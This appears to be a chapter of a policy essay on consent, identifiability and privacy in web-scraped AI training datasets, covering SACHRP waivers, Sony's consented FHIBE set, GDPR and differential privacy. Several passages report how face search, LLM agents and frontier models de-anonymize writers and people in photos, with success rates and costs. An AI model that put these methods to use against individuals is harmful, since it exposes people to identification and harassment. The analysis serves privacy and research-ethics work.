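In 2022, SACHRP expected boards to waive consent for AI research on existing data, even when the rule fully covers the study. The committee explained on the HHS website that such research would probably be minimal risk and that nobody could practicably conduct it without a waiver. Where the research itself gathers the data, as when a team develops a mobile health device, the committee expected participants to give consent.

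On minimal risk, the committee argued that the collection and use of data are now a ubiquitous part of everyday life. This argument fits the wording of the definition, which compares research with daily life, but it is circular, because the more companies scrape, the safer each new scrape looks by comparison. In a 2008 letter, SACHRP had read the definition more strictly, asking boards to compare a study with background risks that are "familiar" to the average person. Being in a training set is hardly familiar to people who don't know they are in one. The risk also varies with the picture. A distant hiker in a landscape faces little risk, while the women in swimwear whom Prabhu and Birhane matched to their names face much more. A board could only guess at the risk of a corpus that nobody has looked through.

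The practicability condition looks easy to meet. If a corpus shows 100 million people, and a staff member needs one minute to message each person and record the answer, the work would take about 1.67 million hours. At 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 830 years.

In the 2008 letter, though, SACHRP advised boards not to decide practicability solely on convenience, cost or speed. A company could hire 830 people for a year, and automated messages would cut the minute to almost nothing. A better argument for a waiver is that curators have no addresses. They seldom know who is in a scraped picture, and finding out would mean running millions of faces through a search engine, which is arguably a worse intrusion than the one they want permission for. SACHRP accepted this kind of reason, because tracing people can mean attaching names to data that had none. It also accepted that including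 only people who agree might bias the results.

The letter also says that the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and that difficulty in obtaining consent is not enough. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tells its investigators the same and requires a thorough justification when the data do not exist yet. Whether a study meets this standard depends largely on how the investigators state their aim. Aiming to train a model on billions of pictures from the open web makes consent impracticable, but a few thousand volunteers may be enough to find out whether face detectors work equally well on dark and light skin. Boards have little settled doctrine on what counts as impracticable. Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues systematically reviewed the use of the word "impractical" in research ethics because writers seemed to interpret it in different ways.

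The condition on identifiable form was added to the rule after SACHRP's 2008 letter. It is probably the most useful of the five for image data, because it gives a board something definite to demand. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, so its curators evidently thought that a model could learn from blurred pictures. A board could grant the waiver for the blurred version and refuse it for the unblurred one. However, a team building a face-recognition system would easily meet the condition, since it needs the faces. The condition is therefore weakest against the projects that threaten privacy most, and a board would have to reject those because of their risk.

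For the condition on rights and welfare, SACHRP proposed asking whether another law gives people a right to consent, whether they would object if they knew, and whether they would expect the waiver to harm them. Its example is a researcher who wants 20 years of students' identifiable grades. A federal law on educational records generally requires the students' written permission, so a board cannot grant the waiver. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act raises the same difficulty for pictures of faces because it requires the consent of the person shown, even if the image is public, as Andrews and colleagues explain. They add that face-detection software may break the Illinois law if it maps facial landmarks. In that case, a curator might need people's consent to blur their faces.

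The condition on telling people afterwards is the one a board could most easily set aside. SACHRP saw it mainly as a duty to debrief people whom a study had deceived, and thought it usually doesn't apply to existing records. Curators of a scraped corpus don't have addresses for the people in it, but they could publish a notice and a search tool. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023), a study of 125 computer-vision datasets built from public data, describes a website where people can look for their pictures in six datasets taken from Flickr, the photo-sharing platform. The site matches usernames, so it helps photographers find pictures they posted but doesn't help people who appear in someone else's pictures, such as wedding guests.

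A board that applied the 2008 advice strictly could refuse the waiver because of the Illinois law or because people would probably object. In 2022, though, the committee predicted that boards would grant it.

### Whether people would object

The best-known evidence on objections comes from *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018), a survey in which most respondents did not know that researchers use tweets and most thought researchers should ask first. The 268 respondents were experienced users who had posted about 2,000 tweets on average (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). Almost half believed that researchers were already forbidden to collect tweets without permission. Pennekamp and colleagues report that comfort dropped sharply when the question concerned a person's entire history of posts instead of single tweets. A large scrape may be closer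 to the entire history.

Pennekamp and colleagues contrast these answers with studies of review boards, in which respondents tend to think that researchers don't need consent for public data. A board that tried to imagine whether people would object might therefore get it wrong. But the survey is small and covers text on one platform, and its questions were about researchers, not companies training commercial models.

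Photographers are easier to survey than the people they photograph, because they have accounts on photo-sharing sites. Open Future's *Use of openly licensed photographs and machine learning survey results* (2022) asked people who share pictures under open licences, mainly on Flickr, Wikimedia Commons and Google Photos, what they thought of training AI on photographs of faces. These people had already chosen to publish their pictures, so their answers cannot substitute for those of the people in the photographs, such as a guest at a wedding.

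Even photographers who publish freely may dislike having their pictures used to train AI. In the summer of 2020 the stock-photo platform Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 pictures for commercial AI use. Contributors whose work was included then left the platform at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. A year earlier IBM had compiled links to a million Flickr photographs to make facial recognition work better on diverse faces. Creative Commons, which wrote the licences on those pictures, acknowledged in *Use and Fair Use* that some Flickr users were dismayed. A woman troubled by a face dataset told CBS News that "if anybody had asked at all, I would have had a different feeling". Her remark suggests that some people would agree if curators asked them, and that they object partly because nobody did.

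### Sony AI's consented image set

Critics of the waiver can reply that curators should collect fewer pictures and ask permission for each one. Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Developers use it to test whether vision systems work equally well for different people.

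Sony hired data vendors, who recruited adults through online crowdwork. Applicants took a short English test because all the documents were in English. The vendors were not allowed to reward people for recruiting friends or guide them through the sign-up, so that nobody felt rushed through the consent form. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the invitation had to state the pay range and warn that strangers might use the pictures for deepfakes or online impersonation. Every subject signed a consent form, including the second person in a two-person picture. Software painted over bystanders, and staff checked each image by hand.

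The median FHIBE participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money, though withdrawal cannot undo what others have already built with them. High pay is fair to people whose faces are useful to a company, but it can make their consent less voluntary. Andrews and colleagues, several of whom also built FHIBE, warn that money can induce people in economic need to take part, and more than 70% of the pictures come from lower-middle-income countries.

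WCG, a commercial review board, approved the project before collection began. Hutiri and Hoag report that the project counted as minimal risk because taking a picture is unlikely to cause physical or financial harm beyond that of daily life. This makes SACHRP's forecast more believable. If a public set of identifiable faces, labelled with age and ancestry, counts as minimal risk, a board could easily reach the same conclusion about scraped holiday photos.

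The vendors delivered 28,703 pictures for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Sony's team discarded 5,855 of them, one in five, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms, and 6,868 for poor quality or failure to meet the specifications. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the submitter was not the person pictured. Checking, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000. The total was roughly $74 per published picture, not counting the salaries of 25 people who worked on the project at some point over two to three years.

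Some fraud remained. The team searched by hand for 400 of the 2,017 remaining people and found 14 of them online. It dropped those 14, although some may well have submitted their own pictures. At the same rate, a search for everyone in the published set would find more than 50 of them online. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay attracted some of the fraud. So even a signed form does not guarantee that the person in the picture agreed.

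FHIBE can replace scraped pictures for testing. Xiang and colleagues compared it with 27 earlier datasets used to measure fairness. Only four of those mention consent, and seven are no longer available because their makers withdrew them. They then used FHIBE, without any scraped photographs, to test CLIP, the kind of model that CommonPool's contestants train. CLIP gave people with "he" pronouns a gender-neutral label with probability 0.69, compared with 0.38 for people with "she" pronouns, as if men were the default. Because FHIBE exists, a curator who wants a waiver for a new face benchmark will have trouble arguing that consent is impracticable.

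This dataset cannot replace scraped pictures for training. Its terms allow training only for methods that detect or reduce bias, and CommonPool is about 1.2 million times larger. At $10.75 per picture, one picture of each of 100 million people would cost about $1.1 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford but a university could not. Matching CommonPool's size would cost about $138 billion, though many of its pictures show no people.

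Consented pictures are also less varied than scraped ones. On an index of visual diversity, FHIBE scores about 70, compared with 86 to 151 for three scraped datasets and 29 and 42 for two earlier consented ones. People in FHIBE tend to stand close to the camera, in the middle of the frame. Models did better on it than on scraped test sets for many tasks, so a good score may partly reflect easy pictures. The company behind FHIBE wanted to ask everyone properly, but it excluded some people, including residents of mainland China, California, Texas, Washington and Illinois, where the law gives people the strongest claim to be asked.

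### Refusals already on the web

Curators who cannot ask people for consent could still look for signs that they object. In *How Do Data Owners Say No*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched for them in CommonPool's two smallest pools, of 12.8 million and 128 million image-caption pairs. Among the pairs with English captions, they could still download about 4.8 million and 47.7 million images, respectively. They looked for copyright notices in the captions, in text within the images and in the metadata that cameras and editing software attach. They also tested watermark detectors, and classified the terms of service and robots.txt files of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, about 45% of the English sample.

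About 2.6% of the images in both pools carried a copyright notice, which suggests about 122 million such images in the full dataset. The notices were in different places, so a curator who searched only the captions of the smaller pool would have found fewer than one in ten of them.

Watermarks were more common but harder to detect. The team checked a random sample of 955 pictures by eye and found watermarks in 106. A detector that made almost no mistakes on a standard test missed nearly half of these watermarks, and more than half the pictures it flagged had none. Detectors tended to mistake other writing in a picture for a watermark. So a curator who wanted to respect watermarks could not rely on this software to find them.

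About 60% of the pictures from the 50 domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. The terms expressly ruled out AI use as well for only 3.2%. These figures are uncertain, because a picture's address often leads to a storage company such as Amazon, whose terms don't show what the website that displayed the picture allows. CommonPool's table leaves out that website's address, and Lee and colleagues recommend including it in future datasets.

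The robots.txt files show how site operators treat individual crawlers. For each crawler, the table covers the pictures in the smaller pool that come from domains whose files mention that crawler.

| Crawler | Operator or purpose | Pictures from sites that mention it | Share from sites that bar it completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | 353,324 | 88.8% |
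| Bytespider | ByteDance | 301,344 | 87.0% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 224,200 | almost 100% |
| Googlebot-Image | Google's image search | 224,268 | 0% |
| * | Any crawler without its own entry | 475,139 | 3.9% |

Site operators evidently want search engines to visit and AI companies to stay away. Some of these bans came too late for CommonPool's curators to heed. Their snapshots end in November 2022, and OpenAI announced GPTBot only in August 2023. Lee and colleagues suspect that many sites barred Common Crawl after it had archived their pages. But every new user of CommonPool downloads the pictures again, and the later bans don't stop the download software because by default it doesn't identify itself as any of the banned crawlers.

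Opt-out registries try to collect refusals in one place. Lee and colleagues discuss the one run by the company Spawning and object that many owners do not know about scraping or training. Andrews and colleagues make the same complaint about FFHQ, a dataset of Flickr faces whose makers let people opt out. Nobody chose to be in the dataset, so few people know they are in it. Both groups prefer opt-in systems.

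A bigger difficulty is that most of these signals come from someone other than the person in the picture. A site may forbid scraping to save on server costs, or to sell the same pictures to an AI company itself. It may also permit a use that its contributors dislike, as Unsplash did. The wedding guest might disagree with the site's decision in either case. Respecting robots.txt is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and keeps some unwanted material out, but the file provides almost no evidence of what the guest wants.

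### What a Creative Commons licence covers

Curators have often relied on Creative Commons licences, through which a copyright holder lets anyone reuse a work, sometimes commercially. The pictures in IBM's collection had such licences. Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reported that neither the photographers nor the people shown had expressly consented to IBM's use of the pictures. IBM promised to remove pictures on request, but photographers had to send in the links, and IBM did not reveal whose pictures it had collected.

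A licence of this kind settles a copyright question. Andrews and colleagues point out that it permits reuse of the artistic expression in a picture but doesn't address the privacy of the person pictured, because the photographer cannot sign away somebody else's rights. The people pictured can also far outnumber the people who chose a licence. The largest Flickr collection, YFCC100M, described 99.2 million items from 578,268 members, according to the Flickr Foundation's *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 2*. That is about 170 items for each person who chose a licence. Scheuerman and colleagues imagine an events photographer whose account is full of weddings, birthdays and concerts. That photographer's choice of licence would cover pictures of hundreds of guests who never saw the options.

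### Emergency research as a precedent

American medicine already has a procedure for studying people who cannot give consent. A patient with a severe head injury may need an experimental treatment within minutes, before anyone can reach the family. Most complete waivers of consent are for minimal-risk studies, but UCSF's *Waiving Informed Consent* notes that they are also possible in emergency care. For products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, 21 CFR 50.24, which dates from 1996, sets the conditions.

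That rule replaces individual consent with public duties. Before the trial starts, the investigators must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come, and publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data. The investigators try to reach a relative in time to object, and they inform the patient or family as soon as they can. Afterwards they publish the results and the demographic makeup of the patients. In some trials, residents could wear a bracelet saying they did not want to take part.

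Some of this would transfer well. Curators could announce a planned dataset, name the source websites, wait a few months, publish the objections with their replies, and later report what the dataset contains. They could do all of this without knowing anyone's address. CommonPool was built from an existing crawl, so the notice would have come before the dataset was assembled but after the crawl had copied the pages.

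The justification for skipping consent in emergency research applies poorly to web-scraped datasets. The emergency rule applies only where patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research may directly benefit the patients themselves. The wedding guest gets no benefit from CommonPool that other people don't get. Consultation is also harder, because a trauma centre serves a city with known neighbourhoods and leaders, while the people in a web scrape have in common only that somebody put them online. Andrews and colleagues suggest that a steering board or charitable trust of representative participants could decide how others may use a dataset. That could work for pictures from one platform or patient group, but for a scrape of the whole web, somebody would first have to decide whom the members represent.

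### The balancing test in European law

European data-protection law treats consent as one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Developers who scrape the web usually rely on a different one, "legitimate interests", in Article 6(1)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation. The developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. People can object under Article 21, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Sensitive data, such as health records, need a further justification.

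The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this ground can cover the training of AI models, case by case. Its members consider what people could reasonably expect, including whether they knew their data were online. A developer can change the outcome in its favour with safeguards such as leaving out certain websites, respecting robots.txt, waiting between collection and training, and letting people object without giving a reason. In June 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, issued similar recommendations for web scraping.

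The main test was Meta's plan to train on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union. Meta began in May 2025, after notifying users and offering an objection form. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, had obtained changes to the notices and the form and did not block the plan. A consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused in a preliminary ruling. That November, the European Commission proposed amending the Regulation to state that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests, provided people have an unconditional right to object.

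The European test improves on the American waiver because it applies to companies regardless of who funds them and preserves people's right to refuse even though nobody asked them. But the developer does the balancing itself, and a regulator might not review the result until training has begun. Meta could notify its users because they have accounts, but a curator who scrapes the open web can at best publish a notice. The guest has to come across it, suspect that the wedding picture is in the dataset, and object. To honour the objection, the curator has to find one face among billions of images, and may have to ask the guest for another photograph to search with.

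## When scraped data identifies a person

A curator who wants to honour a wedding guest's objection would struggle to find that guest's face among billions of pictures. The same difficulty weakens the guest's claim to protection under the Common Rule, because a person whom researchers never contact and cannot readily identify is not a human subject. Most boards would already have excluded the wedding photograph from review as public, but a board that considered it private would still have to decide whether the guest could be readily identified from it.

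### A test made for locked files

Information is identifiable if the subject's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator", or is attached to the information, like the name on a patient's file. Whether information is identifiable can therefore depend on who holds it and how hard it would be for them to identify the subject. A record that a private detective could trace in a month isn't identifiable if the researcher who holds it can't easily trace it.

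HHS explained in 2018 when research on coded records involves human subjects. Suppose a hospital replaces the names in 2,000 heart patients' records with numbers and keeps the key, a list linking the numbers to the names. A researcher who studies the numbered records has no human subjects if the hospital has agreed never to release the key while the patients are alive. A law or a repository's board-approved rules can serve the same purpose. The hospital can supply the records without becoming part of the research, as long as its staff don't help analyse them or write the paper. If the researcher later works out who a patient is, the study involves a human subject from then on and needs review unless it is exempt.

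For studies that need review, the seventh criterion on the board's list requires adequate provisions for privacy and confidentiality. In a hospital, that might mean a locked cabinet, a short list of staff with access and a date for destroying the key, all of which a board can check.

The arrangement works because the key is in one place and few people handle the records. But a scraped photograph can be linked to a person through other pictures of them on the web, and no agreement can restrict access to all of those. The test also considers only the people who conduct the research. CommonPool's curators may have had no easy way to name the wedding guest, but any of the people who downloaded the dataset might. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues checked.

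### Putting a name to a face

An early experiment showed how two harmless-looking collections of pictures can identify people when combined. Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014), in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, took 5,818 profiles of people in one North American city from a dating site whose members posted photographs under pseudonyms. Without logging in to Facebook, they collected the main pictures of 274,540 Facebook members who seemed to live in the same city. Commercial software compared more than 500 million pairs of faces in about 15 hours. At least five people then graded the best match for each dating profile. For 369 profiles, or 6.3%, at least two-thirds of the graders thought the match definite or likely. More than half thought so for 610 profiles, or 10.5%.

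Nobody could confirm these matches, since the daters had hidden their names, and the graders may have accepted some lookalikes. The team may also have missed some matches, because it used only one Facebook picture per person and considered only the software's top choice. One in ten is therefore a rough estimate, and the software is now well over a decade old. By 2019, according to NIST, the US standards agency, the best algorithms ranked the right person first about 99.9% of the time when searching good portraits of 12 million people, though snapshots from the web are harder to match.

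Identifying a person from a photograph no longer takes a research team. Prabhu and Birhane, who used face search to name people in ImageNet, warned that anyone could automate such searches for a small fee. In the Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate*, users of the search engine PimEyes describe identifying online harassers and actresses in pornographic films. In September 2025 Senator Blackburn's office wrote to the company's owner about a press report that activists had used PimEyes to identify at least 20 US immigration officers. One activist had said that 35% of a face was enough, though this was a user's impression rather than a measurement.

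Hiding part of a face does help protect a person's identity. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) tested this with photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks. ChatGPT and Gemini drew in the covered part of each face, and face-recognition software compared the results with the senators' official portraits. When the software was set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in 100, 8.1% of the reconstructions failed to match the senator. When it was set to wrongly match one pair in a million, 52.3% failed. Cooper and Farid conclude that nobody should use such reconstructions for identification, and they cite a case in which web users "unmasked" a federal agent and named the wrong man.

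The results are less reassuring for the masked person, because nearly half the reconstructions passed even the strictest setting. The models may have already learned the senators' faces, which would make the test easier than usual. A search of 100 million faces with a one-in-a-million error rate would produce about 100 wrong matches. A searcher with that list and one other clue, such as a city or an employer, may find the right person on it or may harass a stranger.

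### Recognising a writer

Unsigned comments about programming can identify their writers, though they are less obviously personal than faces and few boards would expect it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An AI agent then searched the web for the person. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly, named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

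People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to stay anonymous, so they are probably easier to identify than most. Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify people from the partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Their agent searched for 33 scientists who had described their past research, and it proposed names for 11 of them. The team judged nine of these names correct but could not fully verify them.

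They also measured how small disclosures add up. They split the film comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each, one from a large general forum and one from smaller specialist forums, and tried to match the profiles. When the system was set so that 90% of its guesses were right, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A remark about one film doesn't identify anyone by itself, so a curator checking the comments one by one would find nothing to remove.

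Lermen and colleagues note that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but at a lower cost. Work that once took hours now takes minutes and a few dollars. This matters legally because the test depends on whether someone can *readily* find out who a person is.

The newest models can sometimes identify an author without a search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Their main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Nobody had published the reviews or their authorship, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from what it had learned about them elsewhere.

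On recent Reddit comments, the same model gave the right username, which is not necessarily a legal name, 31% of the time. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the previous year, and 2% for people who hadn't posted there at all. Familiarity also mattered for the conference reviews. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of none of the reviews by people it rated as unfamiliar, and of 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. Someone who wants to expose a writer could use the model's confidence to judge which guesses to trust, since Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more.

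The University of Maryland's review board approved this study, and its precautions would suit data that can be protected by restricting access. Only the conference's former program co-chair handled the reviews, and the AI companies received the text without names or the key. Yet the best model could identify the writer from the text alone more than half the time, so a board that treated the text as unidentifiable because the names were gone would have been wrong about most of it. The practical risk was small, since the companies' terms barred them from training on the material.

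A model can identify academic writers partly by their subject. In a separate test on 34 new language-technology papers, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two people who worked on each topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to name the author, it succeeded for 76% of the papers.

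*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Gloire and Mitra gave an older model a title, an abstract and five possible authors, and it ranked the right one first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. Chance was 20%, so the model did about twice as well as guessing, and the comparison with people overstates its ability. When the other four candidates came from a database that matched research interests more closely, the model's shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the true author 51% of the time, compared with 56% for a random shortlist of that length. An abstract apparently gives little indication of who wrote it when all the candidates work on nearly the same thing.

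### Facts nobody disclosed, and items a model repeats

A model can also infer things about a person that aren't stated in the data. CommonPool's curators trained some models on pictures with blurred faces, and Hong and colleagues report that these models still classified people by race and gender much better than chance. The curators suspected that the models had used clues outside the face, or that the blurring had missed some faces.

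Text can reveal similar facts. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer of a paper in *Nature Sustainability* partly from British spelling with "faintly non-native syntax", which amounts to a guess about the reviewer's first language. Desai and colleagues also extracted factual claims from four other models' explanations of 2,000 conference reviews. A model with web search found outside support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it assessed. That check works only for published facts, and it can't show whether a guess about an illness or a first language is right.

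The 2018 rule addresses part of this problem by adding the word "generates" to the definition of a human subject, so a researcher who produces identifiable private information by combining datasets can be covered. But a diagnosis that a model infers from someone's public jokes fits neither of the regulation's two kinds of private information well. A board could interpret the definition more broadly, since it only says what private information "includes", but the rule doesn't require it to.

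Models can also reproduce their training data. Hong and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers extracted memorised text from ChatGPT, including personal information. Others typed captions from the training data into the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen and got back almost identical copies of the training pictures. A later team did the same with Stable Diffusion without the captions. Hong and colleagues caution that a model trained on personal information won't necessarily leak it.

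Desai and colleagues tested whether a model has stored enough about a person to imitate them, which is a looser test than copying. They gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of each of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in each user's style. They then asked the same model who had written the imitations. It named the intended user for at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had called familiar and had recognised from real comments. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither called familiar nor recognised. The imitations might not fool human readers, but the model evidently holds usable knowledge of particular people who never asked to be in its training data.

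A board can require a curator to encrypt the pictures and restrict access to them, but someone who has only the trained model can still use what it learned from them. Removing one person's data from a model after training is also difficult.

### Whether identifiability is still the right limit

In 2022, SACHRP questioned whether identifiability was still a useful boundary. In an argument published by HHS, the committee said that asking whether someone could be identified from one particular dataset had suited a time when researchers analysed datasets in isolation and gathered most of them in well-defined studies. UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, tells its researchers that the Common Rule doesn't treat genetic data as identifiable without a code or other linking information. SACHRP, however, called genomic data "arguably intrinsically identifying", a description that could also apply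 to a clear photograph of a face.

SACHRP's idea of "virtual subjects" raises the separate problem of profiling people without identifying them. Researchers might combine shopping records, posts and photographs without names, and use a model to predict each person's illnesses, debts and religion. They never learn who anyone is, so on the usual reading they have no human subjects. SACHRP asked whether people would still consider this a violation of their privacy.

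There is a good case for keeping the limit. Ordinary statistics also let researchers infer things about people they can't name, and if identifiability weren't required, boards might have to review almost every table about human beings. Identifiability is also the right concern for the woman hiding from her former husband, who is in danger because he could identify and find her. But the present test underestimates it because it covers only what the investigator can do. HHS could instead ask what an ordinary user of the released data could find out with widely available tools. That would cover clear faces and the writing of prolific posters. It would still leave out virtual subjects, whom a company or a government could treat unfairly without ever learning their names.

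The agencies could consider such changes when they re-examine identifiability, which the revised rule requires them to do regularly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), they must do this together, after consulting experts, including specialists in data matching and re-identification. Counting from 2018, the first review was due by about 2019 and the second by about 2023. It is unclear whether the agencies have completed either. SACHRP's reminder in July 2022 suggests that the committee had seen little result by then. Even a review finished on time in 2023 would have come before the language-model experiments described here, and the next would be due by about 2027.

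### Contextual integrity

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, whether or not the information is public or names anyone. To apply the theory, a reviewer considers whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A doctor may describe a patient's infection to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, although the patient is equally identifiable to both.

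The comments that researchers leave in their arXiv source files are a good test case. The case is easy to decide under the usual criteria, since the files are public and carry the authors' names. Suppose a scientist writes a note to a co-author in a draft, saying that a colleague's experiment looks careless. The co-author uploads the draft without deleting the note, and a developer adds the draft to a language model's training data. The note is about the colleague, who doesn't know it exists. It was written only for the co-author, on the understanding that it would be deleted before publication, and sending it to a model's developer breaks that understanding.

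Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information can override an old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better. arXiv originally shared source files so that others could reuse notation, and Pennekamp and colleagues say it now also cites transparency and reproducibility. Equations and tables serve those purposes, but a private insult in a comment doesn't. Pennekamp and colleagues also cite an analysis of 600,000 submissions, in which 27% of the uploaded data wasn't needed to produce the papers. A board could therefore approve using the source files on condition that the developer removes the comments, which would be more useful than declaring the whole archive public.

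The main objection is that boards would apply such a test inconsistently. Norms are seldom written down, and members would tend to supply their own. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a study of staff at 59 US review boards that found no consensus on which social computing projects need review. The staff also reported lacking technical expertise. In a survey of 263 researchers who use online data, disagreements about ethics did not follow discipline, method or workplace.

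The objection is serious, but consistent decisions are of little use if they consistently ignore harm. Boards could also reduce the guesswork with evidence about what people expect. Pennekamp and colleagues cite research in which social media users accepted the monitoring of depression across a population far more readily than the assessment of individuals, which is the kind of distinction a board needs. A board can't judge billions of items separately, but it could set rules for types of source, such as patient forums, news sites and wedding studios' galleries. Still, if scraping becomes normal enough, a board that relies only on current norms may conclude that everyone expects it.

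### What names, blurring and noise can protect

Removing names protects people from someone who searches for a name and from a casual reader who would recognise it. It offers much less protection against a model that combines the remaining details, as the Hacker News experiment showed. Rewriting the text helps somewhat more. When Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase texts to disguise who wrote them, Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying the writers of Reddit comments fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On a set of private peer reviews, the success rate of the two models tested fell from about 41% to about 15%. Paraphrasing protected well-known writers least, and it changes the text that the curator wanted to collect.

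Blurring a face stops software from matching it in that copy of the picture, but only if the detector found the face, and CommonPool's detector missed many. The caption, clothes and surroundings remain, and the link still leads to the original picture. CommonPool's table also lists the face coordinates that the download script needs for blurring, and anyone who wants to collect faces can use them to crop the faces out.

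Differential privacy protects against a different danger, that of a trained model revealing what one record contained. It is a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure, M. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record, and any set S of models that the training might produce. The procedure satisfies the guarantee if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

This means that adding or removing one record can hardly change the probability of any result. The number ε sets how much change the developer tolerates, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so leaving δ aside, one record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 8, the factor is almost 3,000 and the guarantee means little by itself. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting how much any single example can change the model in a training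 step and then adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

With a small ε, a model is very unlikely to reproduce a picture that appeared once in its training data. But it can still learn from millions of other people's data that certain phrases tend to go with an illness, and apply that pattern to anyone. The guarantee covers only the trained model, so it doesn't protect people whose pictures are in a published table of links.

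Differential privacy is weakest for the people with the most records in the data. If each comment counts as one record, the protection for someone with 500 comments weakens from ε to 500 times ε. An ε of 0.1 becomes 50, and e^50 is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. A developer could instead count all of a person's comments as one record, which is easy when they share a username. But for a wedding guest who may appear in dozens of strangers' photographs, the developer would first have to run face recognition on the whole collection to find out which pictures show the same person.

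## Inspecting a dataset too large to read

Curators can blur a face or delete a medical record only after they find it, and nobody has looked at most of the items in a web-scale dataset. Boards are poorly prepared for this because they normally rely on the investigators' protocol to describe what will happen. The physicians in the exercise study may leave something out of theirs, but they know what they will measure and in whom, so the board can ask them. CommonPool's curators could have written an honest protocol that listed every filter and threshold, and the board still would not have learned whether the pool contained anyone's passport, because the curators didn't know.

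LAION was in the same position. Its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, was unaware of any child abuse images in LAION-5B but admitted to Bloomberg that "he did not review the data in great depth", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Yet LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021, as 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports. A board that questioned them would have learned that they suspected such images were present, but somebody would have had to measure the dataset to find out how many there were.

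### A census of ImageNet

Prabhu and Birhane inspected the most widely used part of ImageNet, about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, by running ready-made models over all of it. Two of the models, DEX and InsightFace, counted people and estimated their age and gender, and another scored each picture for sexual content. Prabhu and Birhane compiled the results into a table of about 60 measurements for each category, which they call a census.

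InsightFace found 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures, but the count depends a good deal on the program. In the training pictures, which make up nearly all of the set, InsightFace counted 97,678 people and DEX counted 132,201, about a third more. Prabhu and Birhane note that DEX more often detects a person where there is none. The two programs agreed closely on which categories contain many people (a correlation of 0.97), less well on the balance of men and women (0.72), and poorly on age (0.57). The census therefore gives a usable estimate of how many people are in ImageNet but a weak one of their ages, and a reviewer would particularly want to know about children. Prabhu and Birhane did find infants or children in 30 categories, including predictable ones such as "crib" and "bib" but also "screwdriver".

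They then looked for voyeuristic and pornographic pictures. The dataset's 1.3 million images were too many to inspect by hand, so the team averaged the sexual-content scores within each category and chose a cluster of five categories that scored high and showed mostly young women (bikinis, two kinds of one-piece swimsuit, miniskirts and bras). Five volunteers labelled the roughly 7,000 pictures in these categories by hand, and the team kept only those on which all five agreed. The final list has 61 pictures (the paper's summary gives 62), including 24 that voyeurs had taken of women in bikinis on beaches.

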